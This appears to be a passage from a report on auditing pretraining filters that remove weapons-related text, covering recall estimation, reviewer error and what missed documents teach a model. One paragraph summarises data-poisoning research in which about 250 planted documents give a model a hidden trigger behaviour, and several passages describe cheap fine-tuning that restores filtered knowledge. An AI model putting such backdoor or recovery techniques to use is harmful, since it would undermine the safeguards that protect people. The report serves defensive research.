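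The combination did best in four of these five cases. On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores predicted errors poorly, but adding bands made it better than random sampling. On another dataset of handwritten digits, with 80 labels, importance sampling alone scored 3.44 and the combination scored 2.20. Marchant and Rubinstein's method scored higher still on MNIST, at 10.31, but it updates the chances of selection, which requires labels to arrive in several batches.

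These results support importance sampling where scores are informative, but the invented filter's misses are harder to estimate because they are much rarer. The lowest error rate in the table, 0.44%, is more than 80 times the filter's elusion rate. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also find that importance sampling is not guaranteed to help when the selection probabilities match the real errors poorly, and extreme weights make the estimate unstable. They divide labels among bands in proportion to size because the best allocation depends on hit rates that are unknown before labelling. A developer should expect importance sampling to improve the estimate of misses near the threshold but reveal little more about those far below it.

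### When to stop reviewing

Legal and medical researchers also have to decide how far down a ranking to go. They usually have software rank the documents, then read from the top until they think they have found enough relevant ones. The documents they leave unread correspond to the data a filter keeps.

Many stopping rules are rough guides without statistical backing. One, named after the legal sample of 2,399 documents, stops a review after that many documents plus 1.2 times the number of relevant ones found so far. *When to stop reviewing* describes two others. Reviewers can stop after a long run of irrelevant studies, or they can estimate the number of relevant studies from a small random sample and stop when they have found that many. If five out of 100 sampled studies are relevant, the estimate for a collection of 10,000 is about 500, but the sample is compatible with anything from about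 160 to 1,130.

*Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* argues that reviewers should state both their target recall and their confidence that they have reached it. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) propose such criteria in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*. Their test calculates the probability that a random sample of the unread records would contain so few relevant ones if recall were below the target.

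*Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* reports that, of 96 evidence reviews that let software exclude studies, 57 did not state a stopping criterion. Only seven discussed the possible biases or limitations of excluding studies automatically.

A common rule in legal review is to estimate recall after each batch and stop the first time the estimate reaches the target. Reviews that follow this rule tend to stop when the estimate is too high by chance and so fall short of the target. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a collection in which every document is relevant and the target is 50% recall. If reviewers track their progress with a random sample of ten documents and stop once they have found five of them, they will have found only 45.5% of the collection on average. The error shrinks as the sample grows.

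The same thing can happen to a developer who keeps adjusting a filter until it passes. Suppose the audit has a 5% chance of passing a filter whose recall is just below 95%. If the developer makes a trivial change after each failure and tests again on a fresh sample, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten such filters will pass. Reusing the old sample is worse, because retraining the classifier on the hazardous documents found in the first audit makes it catch those documents. A second audit of the same sample will then probably find none, however many similar documents remain in the data.

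Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require the developer to fix both the filter and the audit rule before looking at the labels. To compare several thresholds, the developer can fix a list in advance and test them in order, starting with the lowest, which removes the most text, and moving up until one fails. The chance of approving a threshold with too little recall stays at 5%, because that can only happen if the first inadequate threshold in the sequence passes by luck.

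Lewis and colleagues instead start with a random sample of the documents that the search is meant to find. The developer decides in advance how many of them the filter must catch. With 200 hazardous documents, it must catch at least 196 for the developer to be 95% confident that recall is at least 95%. The smallest sample that can support this conclusion is 59 documents, and the filter must catch them all. At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding 59 hazardous documents takes about 59,000 random labels, so this method takes about as much labeling as sampling the retained data. But the developer can label the documents before building the filter, keep them out of the classifier's training data, and use them to set its threshold.

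All these rules use a recall target set in advance. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) criticises rules that certify a recall target but ignore the cost of reaching it. It instead bases the decision to stop on how stopping is expected to affect the choice the review is meant to inform. For a filter, this would be close to the expected-cost rule for setting a threshold.

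### When reviewers make mistakes

The calculations so far assume that reviewers label every document correctly. This assumption matters far more at an elusion rate of 1 in 19,000 than in an ordinary test. If a reviewer wrongly calls 0.1% of harmless documents hazardous, a sample of 57,000 will produce about 57 false hits and about three real ones. Scaling up from these 60 hits gives an estimate of 400,000 missed documents and a recall of 49%, when the true recall is 95%.

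Such errors are to be expected. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* notes that the human decisions it used as a reference probably contain mistakes, because reviewers get tired and tend to include too much. A reviewer looking for weapons-related text may also prefer to flag a paper they are unsure about.

Subtracting the expected false hits doesn't work well, because the developer would need to know the false-flag rate almost exactly. If 60 of 57,000 labels are hits, assuming a false-flag rate of 0.1% leaves about three real ones. Assuming 0.09% gives a corrected estimate of 58,000 misses and 87% recall, while assuming 0.105% gives about 1,000 misses and 99.7% recall.

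A better remedy is to have a second person review every hit. This adds only 60 documents to the 57,000, so the developer can use a specialist and allow ten minutes or more for each. The hits should be mixed with harmless documents so that the second reviewer doesn't know which ones the first reviewer flagged. If the second reviewer also wrongly flags 10% of the 57 false hits, about six remain, which is twice the number of real ones. Documents that confuse one reviewer are likely to confuse another, so a small panel may have to settle the remaining cases using the written definition.

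Reviewing hits a second time is even more valuable with importance sampling. In the example above, one hit at a very low score represented 76,000 documents, so one wrong label there could reduce the estimated recall by 15 percentage points.

Reviewers also overlook hazardous documents, and rereading the hits won't reveal those errors. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the hazardous documents they read, guaranteeing 95% recall from a sample without hits takes about 71,000 labels instead of 57,000. The developer can measure reviewers' recall by mixing documents already known to be hazardous into their work. If they recognise 80 out of 100, their recall is 80%, give or take eight points. A second reviewer can also catch oversights by reading a random part of the sample in full, but won't find documents that both reviewers misjudge.

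When recall is estimated rather than guaranteed, the effects of overlooking hazardous documents can cancel out. If reviewers recognise 80% of the hazardous documents in both the flagged and the retained data, both counts fall by a fifth, and a filter with 95% recall is still estimated at 95%. But the documents that the filter missed may also be harder for people to recognise. If reviewers recognise 80% of the hazardous documents that the filter caught but only 50% of those it missed, the estimate rises to 96.8%. The known documents that a developer mixes into the reviewers' work should therefore include some that the filter missed.

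## What missed documents do to the trained model

An audit can show that the filter missed about 20,000 of the 400,000 hazardous documents in the invented corpus, but whether that is few enough depends on what a model learns from them. Researchers can measure this by training models on corpora filtered to different degrees, though so far they have mostly used harmless proxies and small models.

### The share missed and the number missed

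Recall is a share of the hazardous documents, so it doesn't reveal how many remain in the training data:

missed documents = documents in the corpus × prevalence × (1 − recall)

If 0.1% of documents are hazardous, a filter with 95% recall leaves 20,000 hazardous documents in a corpus of 400 million and 200,000 in a corpus of 4 billion. The elusion rate is the same in both cases, with 1 in 19,000 retained documents hazardous, so an audit of the retained data would give the same result for both. To leave only 20,000 in the larger corpus, the developer would need 99.5% recall. In the bell-curve model of the worked example's filter, reaching that recall raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 24%, so the filter removes about 950 million harmless documents instead of 200 million.

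It isn't clear whether the number of missed documents or their share of the corpus matters more. If a model learns a fact after training on it a fixed number of times, the number matters regardless of how much other text the corpus contains. If training on other text makes the model forget the fact, the share matters too. The extra documents in a larger corpus may also repeat information already in the smaller one.

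Recall is a poor guide to how many facts a filter removes, because the same fact can appear in several documents. This table gives the chance that at least one document containing a particular fact stays in the training data if the filter misses documents at random.

| Hazardous documents that contain the fact | 95% recall | 99% recall | 99.9% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
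| 200 | over 99.9% | 87% | 18% |

At 95% recall, the filter completely removes most facts that appear only once but hardly any that appear 200 times. A model may not learn a fact from one surviving copy, but on average ten of the 200 copies survive at 95% recall, compared with two at 99%. In a corpus ten times larger, a fact in the middle row could move to the bottom row.

Real filters miss some kinds of documents more often than others. A filter that fails on lecture transcripts may keep all 20 copies of a fact that circulates mainly in lectures and remove all 20 copies of one that appears only in papers. It could have the same recall as a filter that misses documents at random, but the model would learn some subjects thoroughly instead of a little about all of them. Thorough knowledge of one difficult step may be more useful to someone trying to build a weapon than a little knowledge of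 every step.

### Four filter combinations with similar results

O'Brien and colleagues made the most direct comparison of stricter and looser filters. Their strict filter removed every document that the word list flagged, while the looser one removed only those that the classifier also flagged. They trained models with all four combinations of strict or loose filtering in pretraining and in the final training stage. They then tested each model on the proxy questions, first by having it choose between four answers, and separately by measuring the probability it assigned to each answer when it was not shown the alternatives.

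| Pretraining filter | Final-stage filter | Choosing between answers | Answers scored separately | Proxy average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Looser | 34.0% | 26.8% | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Looser | Looser | 35.3% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Looser | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 31.0% | 56.2% |

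Random guessing scores 25%, so the filters removed between 59% and 67% of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. Chen and colleagues achieved a 33% reduction on their own measure. General scores stayed within two points of the unfiltered model's.

The four proxy averages are within 1.1 points of each other, too close to rank the filters. The two tests have 868 and 1,076 questions, so each average has a standard error of about one point from the choice of questions alone. The order also changes with the test, as the strictest combination did best when answers were scored separately but third best when the model chose between them.

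The choice of test questions can create an apparent difference between filters. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 405 questions from their multiple-choice test because three other models could answer them correctly from the options alone. On the excluded questions, the model with strict filtering throughout scored 49.1%, and the one with a looser filter in the final stage scored 56.8%. On the remaining questions, the order reversed, with 34.7% for the strict filter and 33.9% for the looser one. A developer who used the full benchmark would have concluded that the stricter filter removed more knowledge, when much of the gap may have come from skill at guessing.

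The comparison suggests that the looser filter was the better choice in the final stage. Its classifier returned almost half of the flagged documents to the training data, and the model's proxy scores hardly changed, so the model probably learned little of the target knowledge from those documents. The strict filter also lowered scores on MMLU, the only one of the four general tests that covers academic knowledge, though the average of the four doesn't show this. The unfiltered model scored 44.9% on MMLU. Models with the strict filter in the final stage scored 43.2%, while those with the looser one scored 44.8% and 43.9%.

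The results don't show that extra recall has no benefit, because the team did not measure the two filters' recall on the training corpus. The looser filter's recall can't exceed the strict filter's, but it could be one point lower or ten. A stricter filter also had little room to do better, because all four models were within two points of guessing when answers were scored separately.

A test with a clearly weaker filter would be more informative. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model on data filtered at the higher classifier threshold of 0.5, but their results table covers only the four combinations above. The case for a high threshold would be strong if that model had also scored about 30%, whereas a score of 36% would have told the developer that the documents between the two thresholds matter.

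The team also trained the models only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the standard benchmark, so filtering could remove only limited knowledge. A larger model trained for longer might learn more from the same missed documents, which could widen the gap between the filters.

### Flipped labels and very low thresholds

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tested the effect of errors more directly, using medicine as the content to filter out. They flipped labels at random, so that some medical text stayed in the training data and some harmless text was removed, and measured how much less effective the filtering became. The first errors reduced its effectiveness the most, and each further increase in the error rate had a smaller effect.

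This could happen if each tenfold increase in the number of hazardous documents adds the same amount to what a model knows. Filtering the invented corpus at 95% recall cuts the number of hazardous documents from 400,000 to 20,000, a factor of 20. Raising recall to 99% leaves 4,000, a further factor of five, and reduces the model's knowledge by more than half as much as the first cut did. Raising it to 99.9% removes only another 3,600 documents, but this is a factor of ten, so it reduces the model's knowledge more than the step from 95% to 99%. The assumption must fail at some point, since a model can't learn much from a handful of pages, but the developer doesn't know how few documents that takes.

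On this view, the last few points of recall matter much more than the similar scores of O'Brien and colleagues' filters suggest. The two findings may still be compatible. Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicts medical text, which can reveal small changes in knowledge that a multiple-choice test cannot detect when scores are near chance. Their flipped labels also removed harmless text, so missed documents didn't cause all of the damage. Random errors also leave a small sample of the whole subject in the corpus, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document.

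The main results used the classifier threshold that gave the best F1. A second experiment filtered more aggressively by setting the threshold far lower. As the models grew, this aggressive filtering came closer to the ideal trade-off, which removes all of a model's medical knowledge and nothing else. However, the models performed worse overall than those trained with a more moderate filter.

Rathi and Radford conclude that a developer with enough computing power can turn a poor classifier into a good filter by lowering its threshold. Extra computing can make up for some of the harmless text this removes, but it can't undo what a model has learned from missed documents. This conclusion is harder to apply to a hazard much rarer than medicine, because nearly all of the extra text removed would be harmless.

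They also warn that much larger models might learn from the few samples the filter misses. In their experiments, which went up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering became more effective as models grew, even with an imperfect classifier. If larger models were already making much better use of the missed text, the advantage of filtering should have shrunk. But this trend is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

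### How few examples are enough

Rathi and Radford give an early example of a model learning from small amounts of text. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was trained on English documents that occasionally contained short French passages, and its developers found that a suitable prompt could get it to produce some basic French. But a language may be unusually easy to learn from fragments, because every French sentence gives practice in the same grammar and common words, whereas a missed document about one laboratory method does little to teach another.

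In a data poisoning attack, someone plants documents in a corpus to give the trained model a hidden behaviour. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack's success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the corpus. If the same were true of hazardous knowledge, 20,000 missed documents would be far too many, and a larger corpus would make the problem worse at any fixed recall.

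Missed documents are only weakly analogous to poisoned ones. An attacker designs every poisoned document to teach the same behaviour, such as producing gibberish after a particular phrase, and that phrase appears nowhere else, so no other text interferes. Missed documents cover many subjects, and nobody wrote them to train a model. Carrying out a complicated procedure also takes many connected facts, while the hidden behaviour takes one association. The poisoning results show that a large corpus doesn't necessarily dilute the effect of a small number of documents, but they don't indicate how many documents a model needs to learn a difficult science.

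Mislabelled data is a closer comparison, because a missed document is one that the filter has labelled harmless. Rathi and Radford cite Shilov and colleagues (2025) among researchers who worry that models which learn efficiently might learn from only a few mislabelled examples. Shilov and colleagues work on a training method that relies less on perfect labels. It is meant to confine the hazardous knowledge to a small set of the model's parameters, which the developer can then delete. In principle, unlabelled hazardous text would also tend to strengthen those parameters, so deleting them would remove some of what the model learned from missed documents. But the results of experiments with mislabelled data depend on which labels are wrong. Errors introduced at random include many obvious examples, whereas a filter mostly misses the documents that look least like other hazardous documents.

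O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own filtered models by fine-tuning them on two passes through the papers in the proxy collection, 305 million tokens in total. The models' scores rose but remained noticeably below the unfiltered model's. If the 20,000 missed documents in the invented corpus were as long as the average document in O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining data, they would contain about 24 million tokens, less than a tenth of the amount used in the attack.

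This is the best evidence that 20,000 missed documents might do limited damage, but it has gaps. A model may learn differently from documents scattered through pretraining than from the same documents at the end. The model may also have learned something useful even though it scored below the unfiltered model. And the attack used only one model size.

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners studied models trained on protein sequences instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report that removing viral proteins from the training data reduced performance on those proteins more as models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Performance on other proteins changed little. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance, using about $80 of computing for the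 largest model.

Larger filtered models can know more than smaller ones even as the effect of filtering grows. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, scaling up improved the filtered model about 36% as much as the unfiltered one. The filter had removed all the proteins labelled as viral, so much of that improvement probably came from what the model learned about other proteins, including related ones. Some knowledge can therefore return even when recall is close to 100%, and catching more documents won't prevent it.

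### Too little filtering or too much

In their summary for EleutherAI, O'Brien and colleagues write that "underfiltering is a more common concern than overfiltering". They were surprised that removing about a tenth of the training data barely changed most general scores. If removing that much text, most of it harmless, does no obvious damage, a developer who is unsure about a document should usually remove it. O'Brien and colleagues also expect better classifiers to achieve the same result while removing far less.

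The opposing worry is about dual-use knowledge, the biology and chemistry that appear in ordinary science but are also relevant to weapons. A narrow filter may leave in enough of this knowledge for the model to help with weapons. A filter broad enough to prevent this could make the model much less useful to researchers in those fields, including people who develop vaccines and treatments. On this view, scores on general benchmarks are the wrong test, because they barely cover the few subjects where the model gets worse.

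A large loss in biology would barely change the general test scores, which supports the objection. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and O'Brien and colleagues treat four of them as biological. If a model lost ten points in each of those four and all subjects counted equally, its MMLU score would fall by 0.7 points and the average of the four general tests by less than 0.2. The team did test school and college biology separately, and reports only minor effects on general capabilities. But it left virology and medical genetics out of that test because they overlap with the proxy questions. A loss in those subjects would therefore count as a success for the filter, even though it would make the model less useful to virologists.

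O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much data may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't cover. They suggest that a company that keeps its model's weights private could reduce the loss by letting only trusted users connect the model to a database of dual-use documents, since filtered models can still use information in a prompt. With the parameter-deletion method described above, a developer can instead keep the complete model for vetted users and release the reduced one. Neither arrangement helps a scientist who wants to run an open-weight model privately.

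Another objection to filtering is that some harmful text makes a model easier to control. Maini and colleagues, and separately Li and colleagues (2025), found that filtering out toxic and other harmful text sometimes made their safety-trained models easier to attack. Both teams speculated that a model may have to understand harmful behaviour in order to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues tested Maini and colleagues' models and confirmed that filtering did not consistently make them harder to fine-tune for harm. They tentatively reply that filtering works for precise knowledge but fails for general tendencies such as toxicity.

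Rathi and Radford's experiments with medical models support this reply. Besides training the models to refuse medical questions, they tested whether a simple classifier could use each model's internal activity to distinguish medical words from others. It worked almost as well with filtered models as with unfiltered ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtered models can distinguish unfamiliar material from familiar, which is all that refusing a whole subject requires. The filtered models were less reliable at distinguishing between two removed subjects, such as neurology and infectious disease papers, so a developer who wants a model to discuss one and refuse the other should not filter out both.

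Some critics doubt that even perfect filtering would be enough. One reader, replying to O'Brien (2026) in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, argued that a capable model could work out missing knowledge from general physics, chemistry or biology, and that only a loss of general ability would prevent this. The reader conceded that language models had so far been poor at working out missing knowledge this way. Scale, an AI company, reports with several universities and research groups that harmful knowledge may persist in biological models trained on filtered data, where common techniques can recover it.

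O'Brien has become more doubtful about filtering. In autumn 2026, he wrote that his team's paper may have painted "a too rosy picture" of it, and that aggressive filtering might work for a time but would not remain effective as models improved. An attacker can fine-tune an open-weight model on the missing documents or put them in its prompt. The original paper gave little weight to the second route, because a person who can search for a document can also read it without the model's help. O'Brien now considers that reasoning out of date, noting that he knows how to program but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments.

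Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning run of the kind O'Brien and colleagues used would cost about 50 dollars in computing, though those runs did not fully undo the effect of filtering. An attacker also needs the hazardous documents and the skill to use them. O'Brien and colleagues argue that real hazardous material would be harder to assemble than their proxy collection, which experts had already gathered and labelled. Higher recall is therefore most useful against people who can't find the documents themselves, since anyone who has them doesn't depend on what the filter missed.
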